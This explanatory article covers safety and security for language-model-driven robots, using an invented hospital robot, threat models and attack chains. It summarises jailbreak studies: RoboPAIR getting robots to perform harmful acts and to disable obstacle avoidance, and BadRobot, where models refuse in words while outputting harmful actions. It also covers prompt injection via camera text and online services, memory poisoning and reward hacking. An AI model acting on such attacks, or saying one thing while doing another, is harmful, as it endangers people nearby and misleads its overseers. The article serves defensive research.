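# Unified safety stacks for embodied AI

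## What a unified safety stack is meant to do

A unified safety stack is a proposed set of safeguards for embodied AI, the general name for robots that run on learned software. This software senses, decides and acts in a continuous loop with the robot's surroundings, so a wrong output can cause a collision or a fall. Engineers already have tools to protect against hackers, to handle shoves and sensor faults, and to prevent accidents between people and machines, but these tools come from different fields and mostly work separately. A unified stack would treat them as one system, from the robot's hardware up to its language model.

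*Safety in Embodied AI*, a May 2026 survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues, argues that cyber security, physical robustness and social interaction safety can no longer be treated separately once software controls a body. Misleading language can set off an unsafe action, a false signal to a sensor can destabilise the machine, and a break-in to its computers can cause motion that endangers people. It therefore calls for one threat model for all three fields, which would state what could cause harm, by what route, and what needs protection.

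Within that threat model, monitors would track intent, environmental anomalies, control divergence and communication risks. The paragraph that names these four neither defines them nor explains how to combine them. Intent probably means what a person, or the robot's own planner, is trying to do. Environmental anomalies would be sensor readings that do not fit the surroundings, and control divergence would be a difference between the motion the software commanded and the motion the robot made. Communication risks would include messages from the wrong sender and messages that someone altered in transit.

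The survey describes all of this in a single paragraph, the fourth item in a list of seven future trends. The proposal does not list the stack's parts, define the interfaces between them or report an experiment. The rest of the survey, which covers more than 500 papers, documents attacks on perception, reasoning, planning, action and memory, and argues that a compromise in one can spread to the others. This evidence supports the concern about spreading failures more than it supports a unified stack, because studies of separate attacks and defences cannot show that one joint system would protect people better than several good separate ones. No complete unified stack appears to exist yet.

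### The control loop of a hospital robot

The running example is an invented hospital robot that walks on two legs and carries medicines and samples between wards. Its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor. Its language planner, a model that turns a request and a scene into steps for the robot, runs on a cloud server. Its onboard programs exchange messages through ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework. For scale, the Unitree H1, the real humanoid in *HWC-Loco* (2025), is about 1.8 m tall and weighs 47 kg.

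Suppose a nurse asks the robot to take a blood sample to the laboratory. The robot repeats five stages until it delivers the sample, and these stages run at very different speeds.

The first is sensing. Encoders in the joints measure their angles, and an inertial measurement unit measures rotation and acceleration. *Proprioceptive Invariant State Estimation for Humanoid Robots on Non-Inertial Ground* (2026) sampled both 500 times a second on the two-legged robot Digit. Sensors that measure the robot's surroundings are slower. *KILVO* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) processes camera images and LiDAR scans 10 times a second. LiDAR measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses.

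No single sensor measures where the whole body is and how fast it is moving, so state estimation has to infer both. The method of Gao and colleagues predicts the body's motion from inertial data, then corrects the prediction at 1 kHz using the legs. A planted foot should stay where it is, so the angles of the leg joints give the motion of the body above it. Ten times a second, the method also corrects the estimate from the LiDAR and then from the camera, because the internal sensors drift and cannot determine the robot's position or heading on their own. Other estimators run at a single rate, such as the 200 Hz of *SceneBot* (2026). Gao and colleagues also check the health of each sensor's data so that the estimator keeps working when a sensor drops out, and they tested it on several real humanoids. The check adds physical robustness against degraded or missing data, but an attacker may supply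 false data that looks healthy.

Planning is the slowest stage. In *HALO*'s (2026) experiment with the Unitree G1 humanoid, the software planned a route once at the start of each run, then issued a movement command twice a second. Large models add further delay. *LeVERB* (2025) reports that vision-language-action models, which map images and instructions directly to robot movements, can be so slow because of their size that the motion is late or jerky, and a humanoid needs fast feedback to stay upright. The hospital robot also has to wait for the network.

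Control turns the plan into commands for the joints, and actuation turns those commands into torque. The *HALO* controller ran at 50 Hz and held each movement command for 25 cycles. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), the control policy also ran at 50 Hz, and the joint interface below it ran at 500 Hz. An external computer streamed the reference motions to that robot over Wi-Fi, so the control loop can include a wireless link even in a laboratory.

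Commercial designs divide the work in a similar way. The robot maker Figure says in *Helix* that it does so because vision-language models are general but not fast. By the company's own account in *Introducing Helix 02*, a slow layer handles language and goals, a second sets joint targets at 200 Hz, and a third handles balance and sends actuator commands at 1 kHz. A second-hand summary, VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, puts the language layer of the first Helix at about 7 to 9 Hz. If that rate still holds for Helix 02, its balance layer sends about 125 commands for every output of the language layer.

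A check that waits for a cloud model cannot stop a fall that is already under way. A check on joint torques can run a thousand times a second, but torques don't show whether a robot is taking a sample to the right laboratory. A unified stack that covers both problems needs checks at several speeds and a way to pass warnings between them in time to act.

### Four layers

The loop gives the order of events, and the four-layer reference architecture in *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows where in the machine they happen. The table applies this architecture to the hospital robot.

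| Layer | Contents | In the hospital robot | Link to the next layer up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical interaction | Sensors, actuators, power supply, low-level communication | LiDAR, cameras, inertial unit, joint encoders, motors, battery | Device drivers and low-level buses |
| 2. System and middleware | Real-time operating system, drivers, message-passing software | On-board operating system and ROS 2 | ROS 2 topics, the named channels on which programs publish and read messages |
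| 3. Algorithm and decision | Perception, planning, control, large-model agents | State estimator, language planner, balance controller | Network connections, remote interfaces, update and telemetry channels |
| 4. Cloud–edge and data | Software updates, training infrastructure, datasets, data from the fleet | Cloud server, update service, delivery records | None |

The hospital robot's language planner does not fit neatly into one layer. It does the job of the third layer but is located in the fourth, so every request crosses the boundary between them. Feng and colleagues allow for this by describing the boundaries as logical, not physically fixed. They also do not claim that their scheme is better than every alternative. For instance, a simple sequence of perception, planning and control describes a task well, but it leaves out the cloud and the history of the training data.

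The layers offer a way to trace how failures spread. Feng and colleagues mainly argue that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin, and they sketch attack chains that start in hardware, middleware or training data and end in physical harm. They therefore call for coordinated monitoring and intervention across the whole loop, which is close to the stack Li and colleagues envision. This proposal also comes from a survey, and nobody has yet built and measured the whole system.

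### Safety, security and the three domains

Safety and security overlap in ordinary speech, and Feng and colleagues note that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Engineers separate them, but not always in the same way. One tradition distinguishes them by cause: safety deals with random faults and unintended interactions, and security with deliberate attacks. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), a doctoral thesis, instead distinguishes them by direction, with safety concerning the damage a robot may do to its environment and security keeping the environment from disturbing the robot.

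Electropedia, the official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *safety* by outcome, as freedom from unacceptable risk that the units under consideration pose to the outside. It does not distinguish between accidental and deliberate triggers. If safety meant only protection from accidents, an attack that topples the hospital robot onto a patient would be outside the safety engineer's job. The wider sense therefore suits a unified stack better. Safety is then freedom from unacceptable harm from any cause, and security is protection against deliberate interference.

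Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013) entry limits the term to the part of safety that depends on units operating correctly in response to their inputs. The hospital robot halting because its LiDAR has detected a child in the corridor is an example. Soft padding on its arms also makes it safer, but this isn't functional safety because padding doesn't respond to inputs.

The proposal joins three domains. Cyber security protects the robot's computers, messages, software and data from intruders. Physical robustness keeps the robot's sensing and motion within safe bounds despite shoves, slippery floors, worn parts and false readings. Social interaction safety concerns harm that arises when the robot deals with people, for example when a visitor talks it into handing over medicine meant for someone else. Li and colleagues describe all three in terms of manipulation and exploits. A stack for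 a hospital would also have to cover hazards that involve no attacker, such as wet floors and honest misunderstandings.

LiDAR spoofing shows why a single event can belong to two domains, in this case cyber security because of its origin and physical robustness because of its effect. The attacker sends laser light into the sensor, which mistakes it for a real reflection. The robot then perceives an obstacle in the corridor that is not there, and the planner orders an abrupt stop or a change of course. Feng and colleagues class this as a security incident, because it is deliberate, and also as a safety incident, because it can cause a collision. They add that an unlucky reflection can produce the same perception failure.

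The cause of the false obstacle hardly matters for the first second or so. Comparing the LiDAR with the cameras may expose it whether it came from an attacker or a polished steel trolley, and the robot needs the same steady response in both cases. The cause matters afterwards, because staff can move a trolley or correct the map, but an attacker can come back and try something else, so someone has to check whether there was one. A robustness team working alone might file the event as a bad reflection, and a security team that watches only network traffic would see nothing. The definition of functional safety does not help much either, since every unit behind the sensor may have responded correctly to its input.

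### Three professions and an earlier proposal

This division of labour developed in three stages. Safety engineers first dealt with component failures in industrial robots. When collaborative robots started to work beside people, engineers added limits on the force and pressure of contact. With autonomous vehicles, they also had to consider harm from a machine's own decisions. Feng and colleagues call these stages functional, physical and behavioural safety, each with its own standards, and stress that the later stages add to the earlier ones rather than replacing them.

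Security specialists came to robots from computing, and for a long time found little interest in security there. In *Robot hazards*, Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues (2018) complained that manufacturers were ignoring it. They worked for Alias Robotics, a robot security company with a stake in the matter, but later evidence supports their complaint. In *Secure Robotics*, Haskard, Herath and Assaad (2022) cite data showing that vulnerabilities in one manufacturer's robots took at least 14 days to fix after disclosure, and more than four years on average. A third group, with roots in psychology and human factors, studied how people trust, misread and confide in robots.

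The literature still shows the split. Feng and colleagues compared 24 earlier surveys and found that those on robot cyber security covered hardware and middleware but treated learned decision-making only superficially, while those on language-model agents did roughly the reverse. Their table lists one survey, a 2025 Chinese-language survey of governance, as systematically covering all four layers, so their conclusion that no earlier survey rigorously addresses all four is a little too strong.

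Attempts to bring the professions together predate the stack proposal. Haskard and colleagues introduced "secure robotics" as an umbrella term for protecting robots and restoring trust in them. They proposed security controls at five levels: the human-robot interface, the network, the robot operating system, the firmware and the physical machine. They suggested that such controls may increase people's trust, but did not test this and repeatedly called for more research. A much longer article with the same main title, *Secure Robotics* (Haskard and Herath, 2025), widened the term to cover the overlap between safety, trust and cyber security, and added a model for evaluating robotic systems.

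Secure robotics thus anticipates much of the unified stack, but its third element is people's trust in the robot, whereas Li and colleagues' is harm in dealings with people. Trust does not rule out harm, since a patient may completely trust a compromised robot. The organisational work is also unfinished. Morgan, Herath and colleagues (2026) took the subject to a human-robot interaction conference in Edinburgh with *Exploring the Safety, Trust, Psychosocial, Legal, and Economic Impact of Cyber Attacks*, whose topics included social robots and health care. In Britain, CRANE's special interest group, the *Safe and Secure Robotics SIG*, still lists uniting robotics, cyber security, human factors and psychology among its aims.

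## A single threat model from entry point to physical harm

A single threat model for a robot has to follow an attack from a sentence of input to a collision. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, come close to the joint model that Li and colleagues call for. They put one robot and its supporting computers on a single diagram and trace attacks across it to unsafe movement. They analyzed the attacks on paper and did not try them on a robot.

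### The diagram and its boundaries

The drawing is a data flow diagram, a standard tool in software security that shows which programs exchange which data. It shows a ground robot that takes commands over a wireless link from an edge server, a computer near the robot. The edge server queries a language model in the cloud. The hospital robot fits this design if the hospital runs such a server in its basement.

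Five programs run on the server. A user interface accepts the nurse's request. A vision program turns camera and sensor data into a description of the scene, and a prompt builder combines this description with the request, the state of the task and the safety rules. Another program sends the resulting prompt to the cloud model and receives the plan. An orchestrator matches the plan's steps to the robot's skills and sends the commands. The server also stores the task memory, the library of skills, and the standing prompts and safety rules.

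A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Nagaraja and colleagues draw one around the edge server and one around the robot. The robot's boundary is especially critical because commands that cross it make the robot move. The user, the cloud model, an external camera, online services and the physical surroundings all lie outside both boundaries. Data or physical signals cross the boundaries at six places.

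| Crossing | In the hospital | One of the threats there |
|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Nurse's request in, status report out | An intruder alters the status report to hide unsafe behaviour |
| Edge server and cloud model | Request and context out, plan in | The model returns a well-formed but unsafe plan |
| External camera and edge server | Video from a ceiling camera | A rogue video source takes the camera's place |
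| Online services and the planning software | Maps, delivery schedules | A compromised service supplies a false map |
| Edge server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data back | An intruder replays an old command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, sensor signals in | False LiDAR points create an obstacle that is not there |

The crossing to online services has two routes. The edge server can call a service directly, or the cloud model can call one while planning. Nagaraja and colleagues consider the second route the more significant threat because the exchange happens on the provider's computers and the hospital sees only the finished plan.

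The boundaries also depend on the design. If the language model ran on the robot, there would be no network link to a cloud model to attack, but all the processing would depend on one small computer.

### Finding the threats at each crossing

To search each crossing, Nagaraja and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced in 1999. The letters stand for six kinds of threat:

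- **Spoofing** is the use of a false identity, for example by a device that poses as the operator's control panel.
- **Tampering** is an unauthorised change to data, software or hardware.
- **Repudiation** means that nobody can later prove who did what, perhaps because an intruder deleted the logs.
- **Information disclosure** is a leak of private data.
- **Denial of service** makes the robot or one of its functions unavailable.
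- **Elevation of privilege** gives someone powers that they should not have.

In *1.4 Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark apply STRIDE, a checklist for attacks, to a collaborative robot that carries metal parts to a welder. They list an attacker triggering the emergency stop as denial of service, so a safety feature can be a target. They also list a user accidentally misconfiguring the robot as tampering, although this is not an attack.

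All six threats apply to a running program, but only tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to a message in transit. Nagaraja and colleagues apply the checklist to each crossing instead of each component, because assumptions about trust change at the crossings.

They then fill in the checklist from three public catalogues. MITRE ATT&CK lists techniques for attacking ordinary computers and networks. MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on machine learning, such as images designed to fool a classifier. The OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications covers risks such as prompt injection, in which a model treats text, speech or an image from an unauthorised source as an instruction.

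All three kinds of threat can occur at the same crossing. On the wireless link, an intruder can intercept a command (a conventional cyber attack) or distort sensor data to fool the vision program (an attack on machine learning), and camera images can carry an injected instruction back to the server. This overlap is a central finding of the paper and a good reason for one team to analyse the whole robot. It results partly from analysing the robot by crossings, since a single crossing often carries several kinds of data.

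The threat model has six classes of adversary. Five are attackers or things that attackers control: someone with access to the network, a malicious or hijacked online service, a manipulated camera or scene, a malicious or unwitting user, and someone with enough physical access to insert hardware between a sensor and the robot's computer. The sixth is the cloud model, which counts as an adversary even without a hostile goal because its output may be wrong. None of the six starts with privileged access, but attackers may combine their abilities.

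Repudiation is a threat at every crossing because no component keeps signed logs that would reveal tampering. After a collision, the hospital would not be able to establish whether the nurse's request, the plan, a sensor or the network was at fault, so it could not tell an attack from an accident.

### Three attack chains

An attack chain is the path from an attacker's entry point, through several components, to a harmful result. Nagaraja and colleagues trace three chains, all of which end in unsafe movement.

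The shortest attack chain begins at the user interface. Someone submits a malicious instruction to the interface, which can check its form but not its purpose. The prompt builder adds the instruction to the package for the cloud model, the model returns an unsafe plan, and the orchestrator sends the commands because the plan is well formed. The attack succeeds only if the instruction gets in, it produces an unsafe plan, and nothing catches the plan before the robot acts, so a defence can stop the attack by preventing any one of these.

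In the reference design's diagram, no component between the user and the robot independently judges whether the plan is safe. Safety depends entirely on the model's own safety training, which the instruction is meant to defeat. A robot with a plan gate, which sits outside the language planner and accepts or rejects a proposed action before execution, would not have the same gap.

Another attack chain begins with the external camera. An attacker places text or a crafted image where the camera will capture it, the vision program turns the picture into a scene description, and the cloud model may treat part of that description as an instruction. Because the image reaches the planner as language, it can change the whole plan, whereas a manipulated image in a conventional perception system leads to a misclassified object. Nagaraja and colleagues call this weakness cross-modal translation.

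The remaining chain uses the route the hospital cannot see. The cloud model consults a compromised online service, whose reply falsely states that a safety rule no longer applies. The model builds this into its plan. The edge server receives the plan but no record of the consultation, so it cannot check the reply.

The evidence for the three chains is uneven. For the typed instruction, Nagaraja and colleagues cite RoboPAIR and BadRobot, experiments in which malicious instructions led real robots to take harmful actions. For the camera and the online service, they cite attacks on image-reading language models and language-model applications, so the step from the plan to the motors is an inference in both chains. *CHAI*, by Feng and colleagues, gives more direct evidence for the camera chain. It describes how misleading words in the physical scene took over the command layer of embodied agents.

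Any of the chains could also outlast the original attack. If malicious content reaches the task memory or the stored safety rules, the prompt builder will retrieve it again in later planning cycles.

### Chains that bypass the language model

All three chains pass through the cloud model, but many routes to harm do not. Feng and colleagues describe a chain by five dimensions: entry point, propagation path, coupling interface, physical consequence, and stealth or persistence. The coupling interface is the point where a problem in one part of the system starts to affect another.

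A malicious software update for the hospital robot shows how the five elements fit together. The entry point is the update service, and the path runs from the cloud to the robot's controller. The coupling interface is the installation step, where a remote file becomes trusted control software. The consequence could be an unstable gait that would persist after a restart.

The table condenses the six composite chains that Feng and colleagues list. Among the defences, a safety filter is a fast check that changes a motion command only as much as needed to keep the robot within set limits, and provenance is the record of where a piece of information entered the system.

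| Chain | Route | Main risk | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived sensor or controller | Sensor input, perception and planning, motors | Unsafe path or collision | Redundant sensors, comparison between sensor types, safety filter |
| Compromised firmware or controller | Embedded software, control, motors | Overload, deviation or damage | Signed firmware, secure start-up, command limits, hardware interlocks |
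| Injected messages | Message channel, the robot's record of its state, task | Well-formed but unsafe action | Authenticated messages, access control, checks on freshness and timing |
| Compromised update | Cloud, firmware or model, robot | Lasting unsafe behaviour | Signed updates, trials in a sandbox, checks after installation |
| Injected cloud instruction | Cloud request, structured command, action | Unauthorised physical action | Provenance, minimal permissions, checks before execution |
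| Leaked cloud data | Robot's data, cloud, reconstruction of the scene | Loss of privacy that can lead to physical risk | Less data collection, encryption, access audits |

The defences differ from row to row, so a hospital that bought only the best safety filter would leave several attack routes open. Data leaks run in the opposite direction, from the robot to the cloud. A stolen map may show an intruder where the medicines are and when the corridors are empty.

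Most of these routes can also arise without an attacker. Fog or a dirty lens can corrupt sensor data, a worn joint can disturb control, a lost message can leave the robot with an outdated record of its state, and an incompatible software version can arrive as a legitimate update. Feng and colleagues call their main propagation examples illustrative and leave a complete classification to future research, so the six rows may not cover every route.

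### What two other surveys add

*SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a "systematisation of knowledge" survey, sorts threats to humanoid robots by layer rather than by data flow. It identifies 39 attacks and 35 defences from 89 studies, selected from 530 search results. Its seven layers are the physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications and the social interface. Decision-making has the most attacks, with 11.

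This threat model's main advantage over the others is that it includes the social interface, which covers speech, gesture and human trust. The five attacks on this interface include inaudible voice commands, impersonation of a user, covert eavesdropping and manipulation of people's trust in the robot. In the last of these, the harm comes from what a person does at the robot's request, so the robot need not move.

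Many of the 39 attacks come from studies of cars, drones, industrial arms or four-legged robots rather than humanoids, with a comment that a humanoid could have a similar weakness. One of the 39, reward hacking, involves no attacker. It happens when a robot finds a way to score well in training without doing the intended task.

Surve and colleagues also turn their lists into a security score. They rate each attack by likelihood times impact, and each defence by how well it works against that attack and how fully the robot implements it. If *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the resulting effectiveness values, the combined coverage of an attack is

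1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)(1 − *e*₃)…

Two defences with values of 0.5 thus give a coverage of 0.75, but only if they act independently. If both rely on the same LiDAR, whatever defeats one may defeat the other, and the true coverage could be as low as 0.5. Robots share sensors, clocks and computers between many functions, so the formula probably overstates how well they are protected.

The score, an average weighted by severity, is 79.5% for Digit, 48.9% for the Unitree G1 EDU and 39.9% for SoftBank's Pepper. Surve and colleagues worked from datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, and did not test the robots. They varied the inputs by up to 25% in 1,000 simulations, but this does not test the assumption of independence. They caution that a simple robot may score well only because it lacks vulnerable parts. The scores are therefore more useful for finding a robot's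 weak layers than for choosing between robots.

A later survey with the same label, by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, organises 96 papers on robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most language planners. It uses four nested boundaries: the model, the robot around it, the supporting ecosystem of cloud services, suppliers and other robots, and the wider sphere of regulation and accountability. The survey assigns each risk to the boundary where it enters, not where the harm appears. For example, a poisoned model belongs to the innermost boundary even if it causes a collision in a corridor.

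This classification shows that defences often act where the harm appears rather than where the attack enters. A monitor may block an unsafe movement, but the poisoned model stays in place and can produce another unsafe command in the next task. The hospital therefore also needs a procedure for tracing blocked commands back to their source.

### The threat model as a graph

Unlike lists or layers, a graph can show whether a set of defences is complete, at least for the routes someone has drawn. Each component, data store and outside party is a node, and each flow of data or force is an arrow.

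Gong and colleagues write the parts of a robot as functions, which supply the main arrows. Without the time indices and the history of earlier observations, they are:

- perception: *o* = P(*s*)
- planning: *p* = G(*u*, *o*)
- policy: *a* = Π(*o*, *p*)
- motion control: *c* = K(*a*, *x*)
- execution: *x*′ = E(*x*, *c*)

Here *s* is the state of the surroundings, *o* the observation, *u* the instruction, *p* the plan, *a* the action, *c* the motor command, *x* the robot's current state and *x*′ its next state. A false value on the right of an equation can change the value on the left. A malicious instruction *u* can therefore affect the motors through *p*, *a* and *c*. A false estimate of the robot's own state *x* enters only at motion control, so even a perfect check on the plan would miss it.

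An attack chain is a path through the graph from a set of entry points, *S*, to a set of harmful outputs, *H*. A set of checks covers the graph if every attack chain passes through at least one of them. Graph theorists call such a set a vertex cut. By Menger's theorem, the smallest vertex cut has as many nodes as the largest number of attack chains that share no node. If a tampered motor controller can cause a fall, a visitor's request can cause harmful speech, and a camera feed can leak to an eavesdropper, all by routes that share no node, the robot needs at least three checks.

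The table applies this idea to the hospital robot. It assumes one check on the robot, just before the motor controller.

| Entry point | Path | Harm | Crosses the motor-command check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's malicious request | Cloud model, orchestrator, onboard computer | Collision | Yes |
| Text in view of the ceiling camera | Scene description, cloud model, orchestrator, onboard computer | Collision | Yes |
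| False entry in an online service | Cloud model, orchestrator, onboard computer | Collision | Yes |
| False LiDAR points | Perception, onboard computer | Abrupt stop and fall | Yes |
| Forged wireless command | Onboard computer | Collision | Yes |
| Altered motor-controller firmware | Motors | Fall or crushed hand | No |
| Visitor's malicious request | Cloud model, loudspeaker | Patient follows harmful advice | No |
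| Intercepted camera feed | Network, eavesdropper | Leak of patient data | No |
| Altered status message | Nurse's screen | Nurse relies on a false report | No |

The check lies on five of the nine paths, which is broad coverage for one component. It doesn't depend on whether a dangerous command began as a sentence, a sign or a radio signal. However, the nine paths are examples, and counting them doesn't show how often each would occur.

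A path may also pass through a check undetected. If the robot walks smoothly to the wrong ward, every motor command on the way is acceptable. False LiDAR points may also make the check fail if it relies on the same estimate of the robot's position. A check needs information that the attacker has not corrupted and enough time to use it.

The altered motor controller defeats the check more simply, because it acts after the check. It receives safe commands but moves the motor differently, and it may report that it followed them. Feng and colleagues cite an attack on industrial robots that changed the physical process while the monitoring data looked normal. The remedies are signed firmware, proof of which software is running, and a hardware limit on torque or current that the controller cannot override.

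Harm through speech or leaked data does not involve the motors. Once the edge server sends a package of data to the cloud model, the hospital can no longer intervene. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that an attacker could get the model to pass this data to other services without the hospital seeing it. If the server removes patients' names before sending the package, those names cannot leak this way.

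A set of checks that covers all nine paths would contain:

- a safety filter on motor commands
- signed firmware and hardware limits for the motor controller
- a gate on what the robot says and displays
- encryption and access control for camera feeds, and a gate on other outgoing data
- authenticated status messages, with an independent confirmation such as a scan at the laboratory door.

The motor-command check already lies on the same paths as the plan gate, so the gate is not strictly necessary for the cut. It is still needed for cases like the wrong ward, which a check on motion cannot judge. Provenance would help the gate, because a visitor's request should not carry the same authority as a nurse's. Feng and colleagues cite information-flow research with a similar rule, that untrusted inputs should not influence critical control decisions without verification. The hospital cannot record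 the provenance of inputs it cannot see, so it should trust a cloud plan no more than the least reliable source the model may have consulted.

This set follows from the diagram, not from an experiment. The real system also has loops, because each movement changes what the sensors detect and the task memory affects later plans. Engineers can represent these loops by copying the diagram once for each planning cycle and drawing arrows from each copy to the next. Memory poisoning then appears as a path that starts in one cycle and ends in physical harm in a later one.

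### What the published diagram leaves out

Nagaraja and colleagues analyzed only deliberate attacks on a single robot. Most of the omissions are nodes or arrows missing from the graph.

Accidental faults are the easiest to add to the threat model because they bring new entry points but often follow existing paths to harm. Their likelihood needs to be treated separately from that of attacks, because engineers can estimate how often a joint wears out, but an attacker will look for the weakest path.

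Bystanders need their own nodes. The diagram has a user and a physical environment, so a patient in the corridor counts as part of the environment, and a collision with the patient looks the same as a collision with a trolley. Patients and visitors also speak to the robot, block its way and react to it, so the graph should include them both as entry points and as people the robot may harm. It also needs microphones, because bystanders speak to the robot and the published analysis concentrates on vision.

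The supply chain adds entry points inside the trust boundaries. The stated scope excludes poisoned training data and other attacks on the language model's supply chain, but the detailed threat table includes a tampered skill under a trusted name. Gong and colleagues describe a more troubling case, a trojaned copy of the ROS 2 security package that can steal credentials. An attacker with those credentials can send messages that pass authentication, a standard defence against injected messages.

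If there are several robots, each needs its own copy of the graph, with arrows connecting the copies and a shared cloud service. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which compromising one robot in a team controlled by language models led the others to take coordinated unsafe actions. A second robot that gets its information from the first is therefore a poor independent check.

A physical trial would measure how often each step of a chain succeeds, how long it takes, and whether a check responds in time. A diagram cannot provide these measurements, and without them the hospital can list the paths but cannot rank them. Nagaraja and colleagues name a trial on a real robot and an extension to several agents as the next steps.

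### Starting from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works in the opposite direction, starting from the losses the owner cannot accept, such as an injured patient or a ruined blood sample. Nancy Leveson developed this hazard analysis method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and she and William Young extended it to security as STPA-Sec. Analysts identify the hazardous states that could lead to such losses and draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a program, a nurse or a hospital manager.

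For each command, the analysts then consider four ways in which it could be dangerous. Take the hospital robot's stop command:

- Nobody gives it when a child runs into the robot's path.
- Someone gives it at a dangerous moment, for example while one foot is in the air.
- It comes too late, after the robot has touched the child.
- It ends too soon, and the robot walks on while the child is still there.

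Only after this do they look for causes, which may be an attack, a fault or a misunderstanding.

The methods differ on the emergency stop. Karachristou and Clark list a maliciously triggered stop as denial of service, which is a loss of availability. The same stop may make the two-legged hospital robot fall onto a patient. STPA-Sec identifies this hazard directly because the analysis begins with the effect of the command. It can also reveal accidents in which every component works as specified. For example, the robot might correctly obey an instruction to wait in a doorway when the fire procedure requires the doorway to be clear.

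STRIDE and the catalogues are better than STPA-Sec at finding specific security problems, such as a rogue camera, a replayed command or a missing log. An STPA-Sec analyst might note that the planner could act on false information about the ward, but the analyst might never discover that the cloud model had queried an outside service. The analysis would also miss a leak of patient data if nobody had listed privacy among the losses.

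Feng and colleagues place STPA in the functional-safety tradition, which they associate with hardware and middleware, but the method isn't limited to those layers. A unified threat model needs both STPA-Sec, which supplies the harmful outputs of the graph, and STRIDE, which supplies many of the entry points. The hospital can give a low priority to any entry point that has no path to a loss. If a loss has no known entry point, the analysts should look again, starting with accidents and arrows missing from the graph.

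## How language leads to unsafe actions

A sentence can reach a robot's motors through two main designs, which differ in where the robot could refuse.

The hospital robot's language planner chooses from skills that engineers wrote in advance, such as walking to a named room or closing a gripper. It replies in a fixed format, usually a list of commands or a few lines of code, and ordinary software reads the reply and runs the skills. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) describes a small version of this design built on ROS 2. A model turns a request into a forward speed, a turning rate and a duration, and a separate program sends these to a robot car. That program checks the format of the command but not whether it matches the request.

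In this design, an unsafe request can fail because the model declines and returns no commands, a plan gate rejects the commands, or the robot lacks the necessary skill. A short list of skills gives only limited protection. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog whose language model could call 24 functions for basic movements. They could assemble every harmful task in their tests from functions the robot already had. They also got the model to turn off obstacle avoidance, so engineers should keep safety functions out of the planner's reach.

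A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly instead of choosing from a list of skills, so it covers both the planning and policy stages in Gong and colleagues' scheme. A gate therefore has no written plan to check. The model can refuse, for example by keeping the arm still, only if it was trained to. Otherwise, a check on the movement itself has to block it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) cites work in which text attacks could make common action models produce any movement in their range, often with lasting effects.

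### A harmful request that the robot accepts

Language models usually refuse openly harmful requests, but people have found many ways, called jailbreaks, to get around the refusal. Robey and colleagues developed RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak for robots, and tested it on three systems: Dolphins, a language model for self-driving cars; the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner; and the Go2, which appeared to use GPT-3.5. They chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried to elicit each one five times.

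RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on each system. Asking directly for the harmful action worked in 5 of 35 trials with Dolphins, 1 with the Jackal and 3 with the Go2. For a trial to count as a success, Dolphins only had to produce a dangerous plan for a video clip, while the Go2 had to physically carry out the action.

An existing jailbreak for chatbots did much worse than RoboPAIR, with 9, 5 and 17 successes on the three systems. It often produced text instead of movement, or called functions that the robot did not have. Two simple, fixed attacks succeeded in 30 to 35 of the 35 trials on each system, so the chatbot jailbreak's poor results don't show that robots are harder to attack than chatbots. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". That goes a little too far, since the three systems together refused 96 of the 105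 direct requests, although these refusals were very easy to get around.

These results are from 2024, and the researchers informed the manufacturers before publishing. They show that a typed or spoken request can cause a real robot to make a harmful movement, but they are a poor guide to how often a current product would fail.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A robot may also refuse a request aloud and still carry it out. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a planner whose replies each contained a sentence for the loudspeaker and a list of actions for a robot arm. In response to a violent request, the model could apologise in the sentence and put the violent action in the list. The control software acted on the list, so the apology did not stop the arm.

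Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training, which uses far more ordinary language than code. A model trained this way may recognise a harmful sentence but miss the same harm in a line of commands. They add that safe code is harder to define than safe speech.

Researchers wrote 277 harmful requests for physical actions and measured how often a model produced the harmful action. An attack that exploited the mismatch between a model's words and its actions succeeded 66% of the time with GPT-4-turbo, compared with 25% for direct requests. These rates count harmful actions whether or not the model also refused in words, so they don't show how often a model refuses in words but still produces the harmful action.

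In physical tests, the researchers made 35 attempts per attack using two robot arms with GPT-4-turbo. The arms carried out the harmful command in 69% of attempts on average, compared with 23% for direct requests, which involved no deception.

For the hospital, a robot that refuses aloud but acts anyway may be worse than one that simply obeys, because a nurse who hears it decline is likely to turn away and not be watching when it moves. A sensible first remedy is to have the software discard the action list whenever the spoken reply is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested a more general check, which compares the meaning of the words with that of the actions. With LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, the check reduced the attack's success rate from 36% to 21%.

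### Harmless words with a harmful effect

A consistency check, which compares words with actions, cannot help when both look harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that a model may refuse a request that names the harm but accept one that describes only the movements that cause it. With GPT-4-turbo, such rewording led to the harmful action 65% of the time. With LLaVA-1.5, the consistency check reduced the rewording's success rate only from 60% to 58%.

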